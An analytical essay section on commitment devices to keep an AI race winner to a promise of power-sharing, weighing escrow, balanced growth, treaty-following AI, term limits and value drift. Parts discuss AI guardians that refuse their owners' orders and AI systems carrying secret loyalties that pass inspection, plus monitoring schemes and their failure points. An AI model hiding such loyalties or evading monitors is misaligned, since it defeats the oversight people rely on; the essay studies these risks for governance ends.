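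Escrow means handing something valuable to a third party, who keeps it if the promise is broken. As Forethought points out, escrow can't hold wealth that a party doesn't have yet. In its example of the United States and China, a country that put all 10 of its units of wealth into escrow and later won 10,000 would lose only about a thousandth of its wealth by breaking its promise.

Software could handle the deposit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) predicts that smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, will be more useful to AI agents in the short term than devices that rely on physical threats or social norms. But a program that releases money once the assembly has met would depend on outside reports that the meeting took place, and a winner that controls the news could falsify them.

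A better deposit would be something the winner can't do without, such as a part its chip factories need. Mohseni shows that this gives the suppliers leverage only if the winner can't get the part elsewhere. If several groups make the same part, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had with no deal. This complicates a proposal in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to spread data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Spreading them makes it harder for anyone to win decisive power, but if someone wins anyway, the countries keep their leverage only if they act together. They might also use that leverage for themselves rather than for the assembly.

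### Growing in step

Retaliation requires a rival that can still hit back. Forethought suggests that two great powers could preserve this ability by agreeing to grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to ignore the other. Each would answer small violations with small punishments. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this with their nuclear arsenals, each using satellites, and later inspectors on the ground, to check that the other kept to the agreed limits.

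The arrangement requires that each side can see what the other has, that no single violation can be decisive, and that both sides care enough about the future. The second condition is the strangest in practice because it may require both countries to stay vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against nuclear weapons for this reason. Two AI powers might likewise each leave the other able to disable their own systems.

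Drift affects the third condition. Suppose a small violation is worth 3 to a country this year, and the other side's response reduces its payoff by 1 in every later year. If the country gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, the later losses add up to 9, so it keeps its promise. If power makes its leaders impatient and that weight falls to 0.7, the losses add up to only about 2.3, so it commits the violation.

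Balanced growth still does better than most penalties against all three failures, because it prevents the victory that would trigger them. Neither side holds the unchecked power that might change its values or let it act on a hidden motive. Forethought worries most that the technologies for breaking away could be easy to build up in secret. If one side does so, the arrangement fails at once.

The threat to retaliate can also be hard to believe, because a country that has just lost everything may gain nothing by striking back. This is time inconsistency again, but on the victim's side. Forethought suggests giving the decision to AI systems that will retaliate regardless. It compares them to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack, but thinks AI could be much less crude and could match its response to the size of the violation.

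Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel. This works if the other driver sees it in time and can still swerve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI commitments can leave people with no way out of a crisis, and can help with extortion as easily as with cooperation. For example, a contender that can bind itself to share could use the same ability to commit to attacking anyone who refuses its terms.

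Forethought describes a less aggressive version in which each country installs AI-controlled systems that would damage its own side if it broke the deal. In the 100-unit example, suppose the system destroys some of what the winner keeps. With logarithmic utility, the winner's loss of utility depends only on the proportion destroyed. Destroying 21% would just cancel the gain from breaking the deal for a winner with an *a* of 0.25, and destroying 35% would do so for one with an *a* of 0.1. Destroying half would cancel it even for a completely selfish winner.

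This penalty still deters after many kinds of drift, because almost anyone who wants to achieve something will mind losing half the means to do it. But it has to be reliable. If a system that destroys half has only a 60% chance of working, the expected penalty is about 0.42, slightly too little to stop the winner with an *a* of 0.1. The penalty also wouldn't deter a winner that had come to love being in charge and would rather rule over 40 units than share 100.

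### Taking the decision away

The same AI systems could carry out the terms instead of punishing a breach. They would control the winner's resources, hand over 50 units on the agreed day, and refuse any order to stop. The handover would happen whether the winner's *a* was still 1, had fallen to 0.1, or had secretly been 0.1 all along. This is the young Russian's plan, with AI systems replacing the legal document and his wife.

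Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, explains why AI guardians might be less likely than his wife to change their minds. They could store an exact description of what they are supposed to do in many places and use error correction to repair any damage. A guardian that works for decades could still pick up new values from experience, so for an important decision an institution could start a fresh copy that has never worked for anyone and tell it only what it needs to judge the case.

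The briefing itself might slant the judgment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest briefing several copies of the AI in different ways, letting some advise on how to brief the others, and then having them all discuss the answer. A majority vote would remove errors that are effectively random, but not errors that every copy shares, such as those caused by a badly written description of the promise. For long tasks where resetting is impractical, other AI systems with less exposure to the case could monitor the work and block anything catastrophic.

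Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any drift of this kind that it wanted to. One goal they say it could preserve is keeping future decisions democratic. Their argument depends on first building AI that has the intended goals. Nobody can do this reliably yet, though they suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. Without a solution, an AI guardian that no one can overrule would be more dangerous than a winner that breaks its promise.

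Two rivals might not trust guardians either had built alone. Forethought imagines the United States and China jointly building an impartial military, run by AI systems and strong enough to deter either country from breaking their deal. No one has created a world police force like this, because whoever took control of it would control everything. Forethought hopes the two countries could make an AI-run force tamper-proof and easy to check.

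Countries could also merge functions they would otherwise duplicate, until none could manage alone. Members of the European Union gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war among themselves less likely. Forethought mentions a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for the major powers to develop frontier AI together. A joint project would give each country a role in the system that might otherwise have made one of them the winner.

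Merging is weaker than the other devices that remove options, because a partner can leave. Britain left the EU when it decided that leaving was worth the losses. A partner also loses less by leaving if it learns to do the other's share of the work, which advanced AI might make possible.

### AI that can say no to its owner

A less ambitious device leaves the winner in charge but limits which orders its AI systems will follow. O'Keefe et al. (2025) proposed aligning AI agents with a broad set of existing laws and placing legal duties directly on the agents. Supporters writing in Lawfare contrast such agents with "AI henchmen" and say that agents in high-stakes government work should refuse to violate a core set of constitutional and criminal laws.

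*Treaty-Following AI* applies this to agreements between states. Suppose the directors had put their promise of an assembly into a treaty, then ordered their AI staff to cancel the assembly. Before acting, each agent would look for parts of the treaty that the order might violate and work out what they could reasonably mean. If the text were unclear, the agent could consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate the chance that canceling was a breach, and refuse if that chance exceeded the level of legal risk the treaty allowed. A state or company can act only through its agents, so if all of them refused, the directors would have to do the work of canceling the assembly themselves.

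A treaty has an advantage over ordinary law in securing a promise to defer, because no party can rewrite a treaty alone. A winner that controls its own legislature can pass a law abolishing the assembly it promised to defer to, and its law-abiding AI systems would then help carry out that law.

Laws and treaties are often unclear. On AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the host, Daniel Filan, says he is only 90% sure the US Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution mentions just an army and a navy. Davidson suggests that an AI system could predict how the Supreme Court would rule. But if all the justices decided to join a coup, the system would predict that and join too, so it would have to assume that they were acting reasonably and in good faith. The same problem would arise if a winner had packed the arbitration body.

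Filan also worries that AI systems might follow the law too well, since the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson grants that even a nuanced version of law-following could lock in too much. He adds that once a government has automated its army, it has already settled which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone thought about it. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* raises the related choice between following a text literally and following its purpose. If an epidemic keeps half the delegates from traveling to an assembly, an agent that follows the text literally might insist on holding it anyway.

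### Guarding the guardian

Anyone relying on an option-removing device has to know that it works. The winner's rivals can't take the winner's word for this, because a fake guardian would serve the winner better than a real one. Forethought concedes that self-commitment only moves the problem of observing the other side back a step. In *Treaty-Following AI*, the parties could publish the instructions their agents run on, but each would still have to check that the other kept using them. A government might also send a forbidden order through a department whose agents the treaty doesn't cover.

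Checking compliance could be very hard if a government is determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for countries that spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. Inspections can also expose military secrets, which has undermined past arms control agreements. AI agents that refuse to break a treaty might reduce the need for inspectors, but only if inspectors have first confirmed that the agents would refuse.

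The worst case is a guardian that passes every inspection but secretly serves the winner. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a chief executive could use AI research and hacking capabilities to build in such loyalties without others noticing. AI systems that help to build their successors could then pass the loyalty on. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Davidson describes several ways to look for secret loyalties. Inspectors could test a system in a huge number of situations, search its training data for suspicious patterns, or look inside the trained model. He thinks the most promising approach may be to track every step that people and programs take in assembling the training data, so that nobody has a chance to slip anything in. These methods are all at an early stage.

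Davidson also wants at least two independent developers. On AXRP, he suggests that they could check each other's systems for secret loyalties, and that a military robot might run on OpenAI's system while Anthropic's could shut it down. If each system independently had a 10% chance of secretly serving the same person, the chance that both did would be 1%. If one company bought the other, or both copied the same tainted training data, that chance could rise to 10%.

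Mohseni also argues for outside monitors, using a model in which AI systems police one another and those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose honest systems give up 20% of their resources. If all the monitors were honest, they would catch half of the cheats and take 80% of what those cheats have. Cheats then die out if they are less than half the population, but above that point there are too few honest monitors to stop them from taking over. A majority vote among guardians is similarly safe only while most of the voters are sound.

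Timing makes every check harder. Mohseni points out that the terms of a commitment device are a bargain that reflects how strong each side is when they make it. The weaker side should therefore settle them early, while it can still refuse to go along. But a device built early has to bind a winner that will later be far more capable than the people who designed the device. Davidson wants AI companies to install controls while thousands of people still work on their systems, because removing a familiar safeguard would then be conspicuous. If a company waits until only five people are left, those five can decide among themselves what controls to have.

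A winner also has plenty of time to tamper with its guardian. If it has a 2% chance each year of finding a way around the guardian, it has about a 64% chance of finding one within fifty years. The guardian could improve to keep up, but then somebody has to control the improvements. For a winner skilled enough to disable it, an option-removing device is really a penalty device, where the penalty is the effort and danger of disabling it. A winner that gains 0.43 will try harder than one that gains 0.24.

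Capture is the hardest problem. Mohseni notes that under binding institutions, whether the promise holds depends on whoever enforces them. An enforcer that can force the winner to share has taken decisive power from the winner. The outcome then depends on the enforcer's goals if it is an AI system, or on whether the people who control it keep their own promise. Splitting enforcement among several bodies, none of which can act alone, would reduce the danger, but it would also give the winner more chances to block enforcement.

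### Protecting the holder's judgment

Value-guarding devices address drift in values before it leads to a broken promise. A term limit, as Madison saw, gives power less time to change its holder. Suppose, for illustration, that each year in power lowers a director's *a* by a fifth. If she starts with an *a* of 1, it falls to about 0.41 after four years, when she would gain 0.13 by breaking the promise. After ten years it is about 0.11, and she would gain 0.42. With a four-year limit, a penalty of 0.15 would be enough to deter her, but after ten years the penalty would have to be almost three times as large.

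The benefit of term limits depends on her successor also starting with an *a* of 1, and on somebody making her leave. A winner can abolish its own term limits, so the limits need an option-removing device to enforce them, such as AI systems that stop taking orders from a director when her term ends. Term limits do little about strategic reneging, since each new director faces the same temptation. They might make it worse if a director decides to take what she can before she goes.

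Rotation, in which members take turns in office, may also weaken the link between power and dishonesty, as Kim and Guinote expect. But it also means more people hold power, which raises the chance that at least one has a hidden motive, and one may be enough if she can change the rules during her turn.

Independent critics can tell a winner what its staff won't, but if the winner has a superintelligent adviser, they would need a comparable one to be useful. Davidson suggests to 80,000 Hours that a hundred employees of an AI company might get its best strategic AI, along with a hundred members of each party in Congress and people in the executive, the courts and the intelligence services. He also thinks employees should decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and should ask for positive evidence that nobody has built a secret loyalty into the AI. Deciding early protects them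 from a gradual shift in their own standards, because someone who has worked for a winner for years may no longer be shocked by anything it does.

Critics help most when a winner still has good values but no longer understands the facts. They can do little about a winner that understands the facts perfectly and wants to keep the 80 units. They may expose a hidden motive, but that helps only if somebody can still act on it.

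Screening leaders is the main device aimed at hidden motives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for a general form of it, in which efforts are made to make it more likely that the politicians and AI executives with the most power over superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates have a dangerous hidden motive, and a test rejects 70% of them but also wrongly rejects 20% of the others. Of the 75 who pass, 3 are dangerous, or 4%. If 30 of the 100 are dangerous, as might happen if the job attracts ruthless people, 9 of the 65 who pass are dangerous, or about 14%.

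Screening can't catch a revolutionary who sincerely means a promise when making it. Choosing honest people may still help, because they may take longer to become dangerous, and a term limit could remove them before they do.

### Who agrees to be bound

A contender that expects to be tempted to break its promise has a selfish reason to bind itself. In the earlier example, a promise that bound both contenders was worth about 0.28 to each, so each would give up nearly that much for a device that made the promise binding. Such a device also attracts partners. *Law-Following AI 3* predicts that others will be very reluctant to sign an agreement with a state or company that can't show that its AI agents will carry it out.

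Persuading a contender to protect against drift is harder, because it has to distrust itself. Suppose a contender with an *a* of 1 can protect its promise from drift by accepting a loss of 0.05, perhaps from giving up some flexibility. In the earlier example, drift would leave such a contender about 1.1 worse off by its present values (7.82 minus 6.72), so the device is worth having if the contender thinks its chance of drifting is above roughly 4.5%.

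A sophisticated planner will usually accept the device, while a naive one, who expects to stay the same, won't. Many contenders are probably in between. They agree that power corrupts but put their own risk at 2%, so the device looks like a waste. If the true risk is 30%, they have turned down protection worth 0.33 to avoid losing 0.05. The contenders with the best intentions may make this mistake most often, because they take their good intentions as evidence that they don't need protection.

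Pressure from rivals could partly make up for a contender's failure to guard against changes in its own values. A contender that trusts itself completely still wants its rival bound, and may have to accept the same terms in return. But rivals who think only about changed incentives may all sign an agreement whose penalty is too small to stop a winner whose values have changed.

A contender with a hidden motive will look for a device it can later undo. It might offer a public pledge with no judge, a board whose members it appoints, or an AI guardian that runs in its own data center. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin worries that only companies that would never have misused their power will adopt strict internal controls. Davidson is more hopeful because he thinks most dangerous leaders will gain power step by step as opportunities arise, rather than follow a secret plan from the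 start. Early on, such a leader may see controls on everyone as reasonable, and by the time he wants to remove them, the law may require them.

One way to learn more about a contender's intentions is to offer it a choice between a commitment device it can cancel alone and one that only an independent body can change. A sincere contender that just wants room to correct mistakes should be able to accept the second. Refusing it doesn't prove bad intentions, because the contender may have good reasons to distrust that particular body, but it should then be able to name another it would accept.

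### Comparing the devices

No single device works well against every failure, and Forethought suggests combining several enforcement mechanisms. The table covers cases where the winner has already gained decisive power, except for the row on balanced growth, which is meant to prevent anyone from gaining it.

| Device | Strategic reneging | Value drift | Hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Weak once the winner needs no one's trust | Weaker still if the winner stops caring about disgrace | Encourages good behavior only until victory |
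| Sanctions | Fail without strong outsiders | Fail without strong outsiders, or if the winner minds them less | Fail without strong outsiders |
| Escrow | Too small, unless it holds something the winner needs | Same, and the winner must still want it back | Same as for reneging |
| Retaliation under balanced growth | Strong while both sides can see and hurt each other | Fairly strong, but fails if leaders become impatient | Strong until one side breaks away in secret |
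| AI that enforces terms against its owner | Strong if others can verify it and the owner can't tamper | Strong on the same conditions | Strong if the owner didn't build in a secret loyalty |
| Jointly built enforcer | Strong unless someone captures it | Strong, but the enforcer must not drift | Strong if no builder can corrupt it |
| Merged institutions | Good while leaving is costly | Moderate, since a drifted partner may accept the cost | Moderate, since a partner can prepare to leave |
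| AI that obeys laws or treaties | Good if the winner can't rewrite or reinterpret them | Good on the same condition | Good if the agents are what they seem |
| Term limits and rotation | Little help | Good if something forces the holder out | Limit the damage one person can do |
| Independent critics | Little help | Good early on, while the holder still listens | May expose the motive, but can't stop it |
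| Screening of leaders | Helps by favoring generous and honest people | Little help, except by giving a better starting point | The main defense, though good liars may pass |

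## Binding a promise to deliberate without freezing values

An AI guardian that never yields might be the surest way to stop a winner from breaking its promise, but it could also stop anyone from correcting the promise. If the directors had signed theirs in 1925 and, like many people then, had seen no need to give the colonies a seat in the assembly, a perfect guardian would still be keeping the colonies out today.

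A promise to defer is meant to let people improve their values through reflection. A device that blocks every departure from what the signers wanted also blocks those improvements. But if it permits any departure the winner sincerely endorses, it won't prevent corruption, because a corrupted winner can be sincere. Somebody therefore has to distinguish reflective change from value drift. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, describes a similar task for AI developers, who should build systems that neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

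Strategic reneging hardly raises this problem. A winner whose *a* was 0.25 all along, and who keeps 80 units after promising to keep 50, hasn't made a moral discovery, so forcing it to hand over the extra 30 blocks no moral progress. A strict commitment device could still hold the winner to terms that events have made foolish, such as meeting in a city that has since flooded, but a few exceptions could cover most such cases.

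A winner whose values change can still argue for its new values without breaking a promise to defer, because the promise only requires it to give up control. For example, a director who comes to believe that animals matter can argue for them in the assembly. The promise conflicts more directly with the winner's new values if it comes to believe that nobody else should decide.

### A winner that reasons its way to staying in charge

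Suppose the directors win and spend three years studying what rights digital minds should have. They conclude that an assembly of humans would vote to own these minds, as people own software today, and that this would be a terrible wrong. They say that giving digital minds the vote wouldn't help, because the minds could copy themselves until they had nearly all the votes. The directors announce that deliberation has convinced them to keep control.

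The argument is worth taking seriously. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) describes the same two extremes, and he admits he has no good answer.

One way to judge the directors is by the process that changed their minds. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, includes criteria for whether an AI has distorted someone's values. A change doesn't count as distortion if the person reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. It also doesn't count if the person changed their view because the AI corrected a factual mistake. The directors pass easily, but so would Yudkowsky's sincere revolutionary, whose new values also feel like his own.

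Under a stricter version, people must have chosen the process and been able to stop it. This distinguishes someone who converts to a religion through her own reading from someone a cult has kept awake for a week. The directors pass again, since nobody could force them to do anything. But this version is designed to catch manipulation by someone stronger, whereas power can distort judgment through comforts its holder freely chooses. It would be more useful to know who chose what the directors read, and whether anyone could contradict them without losing a job. Such details can reveal a bad process, but finding no problems wouldn't prove that the process was good.

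Another approach is to ask which changes to their values the directors would have accepted before they won. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) uses the term "preference-change preferences" for people's views about how they are willing to be changed. On one account it describes, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not. When they signed, the directors could have written that they would trust conclusions reached through published arguments that anyone could answer, but not those reached through years of private talks with an AI they could instruct to flatter them.

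Under this test, the directors' new view passes if their earlier selves would have approved of how they reached it. Approval of the conclusion isn't required, because the earlier directors would have rejected keeping control but might also have rejected some conclusions that were right. The view passes if the directors published everything and answered their critics, but not if they reached it in closed sessions with their own adviser. The test's main advantage is that the directors can write the standard down before anyone has won. But they can't list influences they haven't yet encountered, and a phrase like "studying philosophy" covers both good and bad reasoning.

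Equally informed people who hold no power could vindicate the directors only by agreeing that people like themselves shouldn't decide. If most of these outsiders agree that nobody should own digital minds, the assembly would probably protect those minds, and the directors lose their reason for keeping control. If most disagree, the directors can reply that this is the prejudice they feared. Outsiders might agree that they shouldn't decide, since many people want courts to protect minorities from voters, but they would presumably want the court to be independent, unlike the directors.

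It also matters whether the new view suits its holder. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that an artificial agent that updates its values as it learns is selecting its own future values. One can picture it as a series of agents, each using new information to set the values of the next. The directors are in a similar position, because this year's directors decide what next year's will read and whom they will listen to. If they already enjoy being in charge, they have a motive to choose reading that supports it.

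A made-up example illustrates how much this should count. Suppose power has corrupted 50 of 100 winners. Honest reflection persuades 10% of the uncorrupted winners to keep control, while 80% of the corrupted ones talk themselves into it. The directors' announcement then comes from 5 uncorrupted winners and 40 corrupted ones, so it is honest one time in nine. Now suppose 30% of the uncorrupted winners and 2% of the corrupted ones decide to give up more than they promised. That announcement comes from 15 uncorrupted winners and 1 corrupted one.

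A sensible rule would let a winner decide alone to give up more than it promised, but require other people's consent before it keeps more. A winner who wants to keep more may be right, just as a surgeon who profits from operations may be right that a patient needs one, so the rule would sometimes block a good decision. It could also fail to catch a winner who gives away a lot of money to look disinterested while keeping control.

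None of these tests can prove that the directors are corrupt. But honest directors with a good argument can put it to the assembly. They could also ask for a court to protect digital minds before the assembly votes on anything else.

### Why should the later self obey?

If the directors' change of view really is reflective, it may seem strange to let their less informed earlier selves overrule them. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* raises a similar puzzle about someone who is deciding whether to have a child and expects parenthood to change their values. It isn't obvious whether they should choose by the values they have now or by those they will have as a parent.

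Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, makes a strong case for the later self. She argues that people have limited knowledge and should keep revising what they care about. Otherwise, she thinks, they would only be living by ideals an earlier self chose for them. Promises let people shape their future, but they also favor older values over newer ones. Bagchi distinguishes breaking a promise because one's values have changed from breaking it because one already has what one wanted from making it, which is close to strategic reneging.

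She is answering Dori Kimel, a legal philosopher who defends promises. Kimel argues that running one's own life mainly concerns large and lasting matters, which promises help people control, while the wish to change one's mind is often a passing whim. People can also hedge their promises, and a decent recipient will release someone from a promise that turns out badly.

Bagchi replies that only the earlier self can add a hedge, so hedging doesn't help a later self nobody foresaw. A promise to do something unless one decides otherwise is hardly a promise. She also thinks promisees may have to release someone when circumstances change, but usually not when only the promiser has changed. A promise can therefore be a heavy burden, and nobody would have to release the directors from theirs.

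Parfit holds that the landowner in his Russian example can't release his wife from her promise, because she made it to his earlier self, the young socialist. Beck replies that, by the same principle, the socialist had no right to sign away land that a later self would inherit. Splitting a person into several selves therefore doesn't give the earlier one any authority over the later one.

The best case for holding the directors to their word depends on the people they gave it to, not on the directors' earlier selves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a promise gives the promisee temporary authority over the promiser's will in one matter. Another legal philosopher, Joseph Raz, argued that a promise gives the promiser a reason to do the promised act and a further reason to set aside most of the reasons against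 it. On these views, the directors' new arguments may be excellent and still not entitle them to act alone.

Thomas Hobbes held that a promise to oneself isn't binding, because anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. The young Russian comes close to that case because he was mainly protecting his own ideals. The directors' case is different because they made their promise to other people.

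Even if the public comes to adore the directors and loses interest in the assembly, the directors still owe it until people actually release them from the promise. A formal release would be worthless if the winner had manufactured it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses. A dictator could then have citizens designed to approve of the regime. If those citizens voted to cancel the assembly, the winner would in effect be releasing itself.

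Future generations can't yet release anyone from a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Albrecht that a parent can accept a promise on behalf of a young child, because the parent is already responsible for the child. If a winner claimed to speak for future people in the same way, it would be on both sides of the promise, and Hobbes's objection would apply.

For a promise to defer, the promisees have the better case. A rival that slowed down because it trusted the directors can't rerun the race. Bagchi herself doesn't think that people may impose losses on others to indulge their own fickleness. She likes that courts usually order someone who breaks a contract to pay compensation rather than perform it, since this leaves room for a change of mind. A winner could similarly offer people money in place of an assembly, but the winner would set the price. Other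 people also need to revise their values, and a winner that keeps control protects its own freedom to act on new values by taking away theirs.

Bagchi's argument is stronger against permanent terms, which also bind people who never signed them. Thomas Jefferson went further and told James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years.

### Fixing the procedure and leaving the answer open

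MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that people have almost no idea what the best possible futures would look like, so committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a condition in which society can guide itself toward a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, catastrophic risk would be low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

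A promise can commit the winner to such a process without saying what the process should conclude. MacAskill, writing about AI systems, gives a reason to prefer this: an AI that reasons about morality in a somewhat mistaken way may correct itself, while an AI with a somewhat mistaken moral view is more likely to try to preserve that view. But a procedure can settle a question in advance, as the directors noticed about whether digital minds should vote, so people also need a way to amend the procedure.

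An agreement can be set to expire or come up for review after a fixed period. Forethought points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. That provision may have made the treaty possible. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped to bring in countries other than the United States. Talks on a permanent arrangement started five years later, and the arrangement took effect four years after that. MacAskill adds that when progress is very fast, a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years.

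The main weakness is that power may have shifted by the time the parties renegotiate. In Forethought's example of two countries dividing 10,000 units, each accepts 5,000 while their odds of gaining decisive power are even. If their agreement expires when one of them has a 99% chance, that country will refuse anything below about 9,120 units, and the other will settle for just over 1. The stronger country can get nearly everything by waiting, without breaking its word. Both sides can foresee this, so they may race for a better bargaining position as the expiry date approaches, and the first agreement may collapse early.

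Much depends on whether the old agreement stays in force if the new talks fail. If it lapses, the winner benefits from stalling. If it stays in force until everyone accepts a replacement, the winner gains nothing by stalling, but any party can block an improvement. The Antarctic Treaty had a review date but no expiry date, and no country had taken over the continent by the time the review came due.

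One could bind the winner to its promise without freezing values by giving expiry dates to decisions about space and digital minds, but not to the rule that the winner must share those decisions. MacAskill favors temporary arrangements for both, and perhaps also for the governance of any national or international project to build AGI. Temporary governance of such a project is riskier, because the project may already have decisive power by the time its governance comes up for renewal.

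Even a short period of sole control can give a winner enough time to extend it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for leaders who can probably keep power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40 more. A winner with a ten-year interim mandate could do the same unless other people had real power from the first day.

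Courts can already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, though poor judgment alone isn't enough. Forethought suggests that parties could also agree to void their deal if a particular future AI model judges that the deal was badly conceived. They could choose in advance the model's developer, the wording of the question, and the fairness tests the model must pass.

The model would have to distinguish a mistake from mere regret. A contender that agreed to share and then won will probably wish it hadn't agreed, just as a homeowner whose house never burns down may wish she hadn't bought insurance. Neither made a mistake, given what they knew at the time.

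That standard makes it hard to allow for moral progress. If nobody could have known the directors' argument about digital minds at the time of signing, then signing was not a mistake and the clause doesn't apply. If the parties widen the clause to cover later moral discoveries, a clever rationalization may pass for a discovery. The winner might also control the company that trains the model. Voiding the whole promise would leave the winner with everything, so the clause should send faulty terms back to the assembly for revision.

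A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a post summarizing Forethought's paper, makes the more ambitious suggestion that the United States and China could jointly build a superintelligence aligned to "the good". This would avoid bargaining over shares, but it would also replace human deliberation unless the AI chose to leave the large questions to people. Another commenter replies that if the two countries can cooperate this well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus that people know how to do so safely.

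Forethought also considers capping how much anyone can commit early on, for example at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Someone who makes a foolish deal would still have the other 90%.

This cap would protect the wrong party if it applied to a promise to defer. A contender that expects 100 units could promise only 10 of them, so it would keep 90 if it won. Forethought's other version, a cap on the share of resources that any one person or group may own, fits much better because it limits the winner. Another option is to limit irreversible uses instead of transfers. The assembly might receive its 50 units at once but be allowed to permanently commit no more than 5 in its first decade, so a bad early decision would leave at least 45 for later ones.

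A limit on irreversible uses can also do harm, since some good projects can't wait. Neither kind of cap covers everything that matters. A winner that owned only 10% of all resources could still dominate everyone else if that 10% included the army.

**Limits on self-modification.** People can already change their preferences a little, for example through the company they keep, meditation or drugs. *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers a future in which they can choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot might make himself permanently certain of his religion. Someone could also adopt a self-protecting preference, such as a desire to obey a particular teacher and to keep that desire. Even people who fix nothing permanently might end up with very different values depending on which change they made first.

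MacAskill finds this especially worrying in people who will hold power for a very long time. He also expects a dictator to reflect less than other people, because nobody can make a dictator answer an opposing argument. This directly challenges Herd's hope that secure rulers will improve over the centuries. MacAskill's examples suggest a rule that nobody with decisive power should adopt a belief or preference they couldn't later reconsider, though he proposes no rule against self-modification himself.

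A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a discussion of MacAskill's argument, thinks self-modification would make the world less stable because those who lock in their values will lose to those who can still change. That may be true among competitors, but a winner with decisive power has no competitors.

The rule would have a drawback, because the same technology could be an excellent guard against value drift. A sincere director might want to make her wish to share power permanent on the day she wins. An exception could allow this while still forbidding her to lock in her opinions about digital minds or space. But she would also be locking in her current idea of what sharing means, and if that idea left somebody out, she might never be able to see the mistake.

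Enforcing the rule would be even harder. Inspectors might find a deliberate edit to a digital mind by comparing the mind with an earlier copy, if the winner let them. They would have much more trouble detecting a gradual change in a director's values as she stops spending time with her critics.
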